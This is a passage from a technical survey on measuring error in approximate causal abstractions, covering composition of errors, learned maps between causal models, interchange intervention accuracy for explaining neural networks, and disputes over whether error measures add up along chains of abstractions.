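In the toy room, the temperature is the sum of two molecules' speeds. Under the ordinary Euclidean distance, the states $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are $\sqrt 2$ apart, but their temperatures differ by 2, so $k$ can be as large as $\sqrt 2$. With 100 molecules, $k$ can reach 10. If the temperature is the average speed of the 100 molecules instead of the sum, $k$ is at most 1/10, so abstraction shrinks the earlier error.

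Rischel and Weichwald give a simple counterexample to additivity. Take two points that are 1 apart in one space and 2 apart in another, and map each point to itself. A distribution concentrated on the first point and one concentrated on the second have a Wasserstein distance of 1 before the map and 2 after it, so $k = 2$. A change of units has the same effect. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies every distance by 1.8 even though it loses no information.

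The usual remedy is to allow only short maps, which never increase distances:

$$d_Y\big(g(x), g(x')\big) \le d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

For a kernel $g$, the left side is the Wasserstein distance between two output distributions. With this restriction, $k$ is at most 1 and the errors add up again. In the proof of additivity, the measurement functions of the later steps could stretch an earlier error, so these are the maps to check. The modeller therefore cannot choose the metric at each level independently. The Jensen-Shannon distance does not need this restriction.

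Beckers and colleagues also find that not every approximate abstraction splits into an approximation and an exact abstraction. But if each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, a suitable split with the approximation first always exists. This is the order in which $k$ appears.

The other order can fail even then. Let $X_2$ copy $X_1$ and $X_3$ copy $X_2$, and merge $X_1$ and $X_3$ into one high-level variable. Setting the merged variable changes $X_2$, and setting $X_2$ changes the merged variable. An exact high-level model would need arrows in both directions, which an acyclic graph cannot have.

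### Diets with opposite effects

The low-level interventions behind a high-level one also affect the error. The cholesterol case from the first section shows this with some invented numbers. Let LDL ($L$) and HDL ($H$) each be low (0) or high (1), like two independent fair coins, and let total cholesterol be $TC = L + H$. The probability of heart disease is:

| | $H = 0$ | $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
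| $L = 0$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The high-level model gives $TC$ its correct distribution and predicts disease with probability 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 for $TC = 0$, 1 and 2.

If doctors carry out $\mathrm{do}(TC = 1)$ by raising LDL in half of the patients and HDL in the other half, the low-level model predicts disease with probability $(0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25$. This agrees with the high-level model, as do the predictions for all other interventions, so the abstraction error is 0. If they always raise LDL, the low-level prediction is 0.4 and the error is 0.136. Changing the high-level prediction for $TC = 1$ to 0.4 would correct this, but the model would then predict too much disease when nobody intervenes, with an error of 0.096. No high-level model has an error of 0 in this case, because it uses the same probability of disease for $TC = 1$ whether or not doctors intervene.

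In the example, the error is 0 when doctors use both diets and larger when they use only one. This contradicts Rischel and Weichwald's expectation that the error is large when a high-level intervention stands for low-level interventions with very different effects. The intervention kernel averages the outcomes of the diets before they are compared with the high-level model, so opposite effects can cancel. This averaging is appropriate for predicting the number of cases in a population that follows this mix of diets, but misleading for a patient choosing between them.

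We can detect the difference by comparing each diet with the high-level model separately. The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.136 for raising LDL and 0.170 for raising HDL, with an average of 0.153. Beckers and colleagues also average after comparing, by computing the expected distance between the two models' states over the low-level interventions that carry out a high-level one. If a wrong prediction about disease counts as a distance of 1, their measure gives 0.15 for the mixed diets.

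### Learning a map between two models

So far the translation between the two models was known. Two research groups may instead have models of the same system and know which variables correspond, but not which values do. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, searched for the missing maps by minimising a Jensen-Shannon error:

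$$\min_{\alpha}\; \max_{(X, Y)}\; d\big(\alpha_Y \circ \mu,\; \nu \circ \alpha_X\big).$$

The maximum is over pairs of high-level variables, or sets of variables, where the first is intervened on and the second is the outcome. The kernels $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the effect of the intervention in the low-level and high-level models, and the functions $\alpha_X$ and $\alpha_Y$ map low-level values to high-level ones. This error follows Rischel's 2020 thesis and has no intervention kernel. It compares each low-level intervention separately, so effects cannot cancel. If $d$ is again the largest distance over all inputs, the error in the cholesterol example is 0.170.

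Trying every map soon becomes impractical, since there are 5,103,000 ways to map ten values onto five. Zennaro and colleagues therefore let each low-level value map partly to several high-level ones, so that each map became a table of probabilities. They then adjusted the tables by gradient descent (repeated small changes that reduce the error). A temperature setting pushes the entries towards 0 or 1, and a penalty discourages maps that leave some high-level value unused. The method finds a good solution but not necessarily the best one.

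One test of a learned map between causal models used data about coating battery electrodes from a French laboratory and the Warwick Manufacturing Group. The width of a gap in the coating machine helps determine how much active material ends up on the electrode. With the French data alone, the mean squared error of predictions for a gap width missing from the training data was 1.86. Adding the Warwick data through the learned map reduced the error to 0.22. Much of this gain came from Warwick measurements at the missing width. When both laboratories' data lacked that width, the error was 1.22, although the test data also differed.

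Minimising the Jensen-Shannon error alone can give a worse solution. In one simulation, removing the penalty for unused values lowered the error from 0.72 to 0.68 but increased the distance between the learned tables and the best solution from 3.0 to 5.0.

### Low error without information

A high-level model whose variables have only one value each is always right. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* compares such a model, which has an error of 0, with an informative model of smoking and health, which has an error of 0.385. A search for the smallest error would choose the one-value model, which contains no information. The abstraction error of Rischel and Weichwald is also 0 for one-value models.

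The paper adds three measures to the error from the 2020 thesis, which it calls interventional consistency. All four compare a route through the low-level model with a route through the high-level model. They differ in the level at which the intervention starts and the level at which the comparison takes place. Translating downwards spreads each high-level value evenly over the low-level values that map to it. The last two columns apply the measures to the invented cholesterol numbers, for the effect of cholesterol on disease:

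| Measure | Start | Comparison | Model with $TC$ | One-value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low | high | 0.170 | 0 |
| Interventional information loss | low | low | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Superresolution information loss | high | high | 0 | 0 |
| Superresolution consistency | high | low | 0 | 0.221 |

Only the measures that compare the models at the low level penalise the one-value model. Translating its single disease value back to the low level gives a disease probability of 1/2 in every case, which is far from the true figures. The paper lists an error of 0 for one-value models as a peculiarity of interventional consistency, but it also proves that superresolution information loss is never larger than interventional consistency, so superresolution information loss must also be 0 for these models. Superresolution information loss has the same form as Rischel and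 Weichwald's error, with an even spread in place of their intervention kernel. The paper also argues that all four measures chain, though later work disputes this.

In a simulation, which abstraction was best depended on the measure used. The low-level model predicted car accidents among smokers with probability 0.77. When a simplified health model replaced part of it, the prediction was 0.34 with the abstraction that minimised interventional consistency and 0.68 with the one that minimised information loss. For non-smokers, the low-level model predicted 0.68 and the two abstractions gave 0.26 and 0.43, so even the closer one was 0.25 too low.

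### Worst case or average

The error also depends on which interventions the maximum is taken over. Another simulation in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* used abstractions to predict lung cancer under changes to the environment. The abstraction chosen to minimise the worst-case error over all causal interventions was off by 0.22 to 0.28, while one chosen only for interventions on all direct causes of a variable was off by 0.12 to 0.18. Minimising the worst-case error over many interventions can lead to a compromise that predicts poorly for the intervention of interest.

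Many methods for learning abstractions average over interventions instead. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) does so for ease of computation, but takes the worst case over environments, meaning distributions of the noise variables, within a chosen Wasserstein radius of the one estimated from data. A radius of 0 includes only the estimated environment, and larger radii protect against larger shifts.

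On battery data with heavy added noise, the average error was 297 with the radius from the theory and 320 with a radius of 0, a small difference compared with standard deviations of about 150. On coloured images of digits, using the theoretical radius instead of 0 reduced the error from about 22,200 to 215. On two simpler simulated datasets, a radius of 0 did slightly better when there was little or no added noise.

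Averaging over interventions can hide a rare failure. In the air-conditioner example, the first simplification's error of 0.24 comes from the one intervention that sets both machines to 100, while the equally weighted average distance over all interventions is less than 0.0001. Whether the simplification is acceptable depends on how often people will set both machines to 100.

### Exact abstraction in category theory

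Recent work in category theory has focused on exact abstraction. Lorenz and Tull bring together several definitions, including exact transformations and constructive abstraction, by treating an abstraction as a natural transformation. In their setting, each model assigns a kernel to every query, such as the effect of intervening on a given set of variables. A natural transformation is a family of translation maps such that, for every query, translating before applying the kernel gives the same result as translating after. This condition resembles the equation for exact abstraction.

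Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which this equation holds for each mechanism separately, not just for the model's overall response to interventions. In 2025, Englberger and Dhami independently arrived at a definition that, after a correction, coincides with this stricter kind for constructive abstractions. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate abstraction, where the two sides of the equation need only be close, to future work. They cite Rischel and Weichwald on how error bounds behave when abstractions are composed.

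## Measuring error when a causal model explains a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability studies which algorithms neural networks carry out internally. It has to work with approximate abstraction because a trained network rarely matches a simple algorithm exactly. The low-level model is the network itself, with neurons as variables and weights that determine their mechanisms. Researchers know this model completely and can set any neuron to any value, which makes their task easier in this respect than that of climate science or medicine.

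The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) treats a proposed algorithm as the high-level model. As in constructive abstraction, an alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons and puts the remaining neurons in a separate group. Both the algorithm and the network are deterministic.

### Interchange interventions

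Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher suspects that it first computes $S = x_1 + x_2$ and then adds $x_3$. In a very simple network of this kind, one hidden neuron holds $x_1 + x_2$, another holds $x_3$, and the output is their sum. The researcher aligns $S$ with the first neuron. An interchange intervention tests this alignment in three steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the aligned neuron. Its value is 9.
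2. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but set the aligned neuron to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Do the same with the algorithm. With $S = 9$ and $x_3 = 3$, it also gives 12.

The outputs agree, so the network passes the test. Another network might add just as accurately but store $x_1$ in the first neuron and $x_2 + x_3$ in the second. If the researcher aligns $S$ with this network's first neuron, the same test gives 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12.

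Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = P_{i}\big(\text{output of the network under } i \;=\; \text{output of the algorithm under } \omega(i)\big),$$

where $i$ is a random interchange intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is its translation. If all the digits are independent and uniform, the first network scores 100%. The second agrees with the algorithm only when the base and source inputs happen to have the same $x_2$, so it scores 10%, even though it adds every input correctly. If the source input always equals the base input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and both networks score 100%.

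Geiger and colleagues proposed this measure in 2022, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to quantify how faithfully a causal model represents a network.

Even small networks allow many tests. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is "true" if both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are $81^3 = 531{,}441$ interventions that replace both intermediate results, each from its own source input. They built a network by hand that agrees with the algorithm on every test.

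In trained networks, single neurons often don't correspond to single variables. An adding network might hold $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ in one neuron and $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ in another. Neither neuron equals $S = x_1 + x_2$, but half their sum does. Distributed alignment search, introduced earlier by Geiger and others, learns a change of coordinates that separates such quantities. Rischel and Weichwald's vertex map assigns each neuron to one high-level variable, so it cannot represent two neurons that both help to encode $S$ and $x_3$. Their definition therefore applies only after the change of coordinates.

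### Differences from the abstraction error

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction more generally. The researcher chooses a function that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over low-level interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the comparisons into one number. For interchange intervention accuracy, the function gives 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the mean.

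"Compositional Abstraction Error between Causal Models" gives the example of a model of addition that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. Its answer is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits. The average error is therefore 4.5, and the worst-case error is 10.

Geiger and colleagues cite Rischel and Weichwald, among others, for constructive abstraction and for putting probability distributions on interventions, but they define their own measure of error. Unlike an intervention kernel, their distribution also determines how much each high-level intervention counts.

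| | Interchange intervention accuracy | Abstraction error |
|---|---|---|
| Summary over interventions | average | worst case |
| What the test compares | outputs only | all high-level variables jointly |
| Source of low-level interventions | network states from other inputs | stated intervention kernel |
| Several ways to carry out one intervention | compared one at a time | averaged, then compared |
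| Neurons without a counterpart | leftover group | must join a high-level variable |

Copying network states implicitly uses an intervention kernel. If a researcher draws source inputs at random and keeps those with $S = 9$, the recorded activations form a distribution over ways to carry out $\mathrm{do}(S = 9)$. The aligned neurons are then set only to states that some input produces, but the distribution depends on the choice of inputs.

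Abstraction error is also on a different scale from the rate of disagreement. If the algorithm predicts one output with certainty, and the network gives a different output for 5% of the low-level interventions that the kernel draws, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.16. An abstraction error of 0.16 therefore doesn't mean that the two models disagree 16% of the time.

The first adding network shows why leftover neurons matter. Its second neuron, which holds $x_3$, has no variable of its own in the algorithm. Under the 2021 definition, it could join the input variable $x_3$, and setting that input would then harmlessly set the neuron to the same value. If it joined $S$ instead, $\mathrm{do}(S = 9)$ would overwrite it, and the output would no longer depend on $x_3$. A neuron that mixes several inputs cannot join any variable harmlessly.

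### When averaged errors add up

Interpretability researchers may simplify a network in two steps, first to a circuit (the neurons and connections that matter for some task) and then to an algorithm. Suppose the network and the circuit disagree on 5% of tests, and the circuit and the algorithm disagree on 10%. Whenever the network and the algorithm disagree, the circuit must disagree with at least one of them. The network and the algorithm therefore disagree on at most 15% of tests, provided that the researcher compared the circuit with the algorithm on the same circuit interventions as in the first comparison, with the same frequencies.

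Without this condition, the sum can be far too low. Suppose the researcher tests the second step equally often on each of 100 circuit interventions and it fails on one, a disagreement of 1%. If half of the network's interventions translate to that one circuit intervention, for example because half of the source inputs have $S = 0$, the second step fails half of the time in the chain. Adding 5% and 1% gives a bound of 6%, but the network and the algorithm can disagree on up to 55% of tests.

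Under the weaker condition that no intervention arises more than $c$ times as often in the chain as in the test, the disagreement in the second step grows at most $c$-fold. In the example, $c$ is 50.

The abstraction error needs no such condition, because it depends on the worst intervention, however rarely that intervention arises. But the researcher has to find that intervention. If a failure affects one intervention in 100, 30 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it, and it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

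### A benchmark with known explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty measures on ten systems with known correct high-level explanations, such as the ideal gas law for a simulated gas and the instruction set for a MOS 6502 processor. They also built wrong explanations for each system. Measures that compare only outputs, or the information in internal states, did not reliably distinguish correct explanations from wrong ones, while measures based on causal abstraction did best. Only one of the ten systems was a neural network, a small transformer compiled from a program for ranking numbers, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence about trained networks.

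Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages over interventions:

$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu \mid \nu}\; D\Big(P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\nu)},\; \tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(\mu)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\nu$ is a high-level intervention, $\mu$ is a random low-level intervention that carries it out, and $D$ is a measure of difference that the researcher chooses. Another version draws low-level interventions first and translates them into high-level ones. Both versions can check intermediate variables as well as outputs.

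To test unmapped variables, the procedure sometimes overwrites them with random values and changes nothing in the high-level model. If the explanation is right that these variables don't matter, the translated outcome stays the same. Any change in it raises the error.

Méloux and colleagues also planted six failures that are hard or impossible to see without interventions:

| Planted failure | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without test of unmapped variables | CAE |
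|---|---|---|---|
| Unmapped variable changes the outcome | missed | missed | found |
| Backup path through unmapped variables | missed | missed | found |
| Wrong intermediate value, corrected later | missed | found | found |
| Intermediate variable wrongly said to cause the output | found | found | found |
| Wrong rule for states that no input produces | found | found | found |
| Intermediate cause wrongly left out | missed | found | found |

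The backup path changes the output only if exactly one of two unmapped variables is on. Both are normally off, so interchanging values between ordinary runs never reveals the path. Randomly overwriting the variables eventually switches on just one of them, which does reveal it.

Whether the wrong intermediate value counts as a failure is more debatable. The low-level model doubles its input and then adds 3. The wrong explanation triples the input, multiplies by 2/3 and then adds 3. Méloux and colleagues fix the translation in advance, so the intermediate values disagree. Geiger and colleagues derive the translation of intermediate variables from matching runs of the two models. Their method would translate a doubled input into a tripled one, making the explanation an exact abstraction.

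In the benchmark, interchange interventions detected a wrong rule for states that no input produces, but missed the omitted intermediate cause. Both results are surprising. Interchange interventions use only states that some input produces, so by definition they should miss the wrong rule. They should find the omitted cause, because replacing its value changes the output of the low-level model but not that of the explanation. The results may reflect details of the benchmark's implementation.

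The evidence for testing unmapped variables comes mainly from the first two planted failures, which Méloux and colleagues designed for that purpose. At most two of the ten systems have any unmapped variables; the logic circuit has some according to one appendix and none according to another. The test can also penalise correct explanations, because random values may push a system into states it would never otherwise reach. This made the wrong rule for unreachable states harder to detect.

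Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations, but those that rarely failed needed more. For the ranking transformer, one wrong explanation failed only when the first number in the sequence was the smallest. The number of interventions needed to detect it grew with the length of the sequence, and was about 2.5 times that length. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the number needed depends on how rare the failure is and not on the size of the network.

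### The dispute over composition

Méloux and colleagues prove that the Causal Abstraction Error is additive when $D$ is the total variation distance. For deterministic models, this distance is 0 if the outcomes agree and 1 if they don't, so the result extends the 15% argument above to models with randomness.

The proof assumes that the interventions at the three levels are compatible. For the version that starts from the top model, translating its interventions to the middle model must produce each middle-level intervention as often as it occurs in the separate test of the lower step. Translating directly from top to bottom must also give the same distribution as going through the middle. For the other version, translating interventions from the bottom model to the middle one must reproduce the middle-level frequencies.

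Méloux and colleagues suggest meeting this assumption by choosing variables and values uniformly at every level and using maps that send equally many lower-level values to each higher-level value. This works if the maps merge values but not variables. But suppose the middle model has four variables and the top model merges them into two pairs. Interventions translated from the top model always set both variables in a pair, while a uniform choice in the middle model often sets only one. To meet the assumption, the researcher would have to generate the middle-level tests by translating the top-level ones.

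They also state that the measures in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* do not preserve composition, but they give no proof or counterexample. That paper states that the Jensen-Shannon distance guarantees that composition is preserved, and it offers a proof for all four of its measures. It also proves some failures of composition, like the one described earlier, but these occur within a single abstraction, so they do not contradict additivity along a chain of abstractions.

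The proof is sound for interventional consistency, which only translates values upwards. The other three measures also translate downwards by spreading values evenly. The proof assumes that spreading evenly in two steps is the same as spreading evenly in one, which is false if the groups of values differ in size.

The toy room provides a counterexample if we add an alarm that sounds exactly when both molecules are fast. The model with temperature $T$ predicts an alarm exactly when $T = 2$, and its superresolution information loss is 0. The next model has only $W$, which is 1 when $T$ is 1 or 2, and predicts an alarm with probability 1/2 when $W = 1$. Spreading probability evenly over these two temperatures also gives 1/2, so the loss of this step is 0 as well. But three states of the molecules map to $W = 1$, and only one of them sets off the alarm. Spreading probability evenly over these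 states gives 1/3 instead of 1/2, so the loss of the whole chain is 0.14.

Additivity therefore holds for interventional consistency but fails for superresolution information loss and, for the same reason, for the other two measures. Rischel and Weichwald's error avoids this problem because its composite intervention kernel goes through $T$, which keeps the probability at 1/2. If each step maps the same number of values to every higher-level value, as Méloux and colleagues suggest for their measure, the even spreads agree and all four measures are additive.

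### Maps that fit any algorithm

A small error is weak evidence if the researcher may choose any map between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under five assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any network so that every interchange intervention succeeds. The assumptions are:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
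- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations still contain the whole input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm's variables from them. After an interchange, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

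The theorem doesn't show that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, but experiments suggest that this is often possible. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models of different sizes on a task in which a sentence introduces two people and the model has to predict which of them receives something from the other. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, even randomly initialised models, which could not do the task, reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. With linear maps, the largest model came close to 100% only after full training.

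In the task with two pairs of shapes, flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network. In the trained network, accuracy fell in the third layer with linear maps but not with flexible ones. Accuracy for one algorithm, which only stores the first shape, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

Additivity does not help against this objection, because a chain of unrestricted maps can have an error of 0 at every step.

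One response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues note that the problem does not arise with linear maps, but they also cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map can miss. Méloux and colleagues recommend using a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable, testing unmapped variables, and intervening on several variables at once. They expect these measures to reduce the problem without eliminating it. Their benchmark does not measure the reduction, because they made all its maps by hand instead of searching for maps with a small error.

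Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the error is just as small there, a small error is no evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm.
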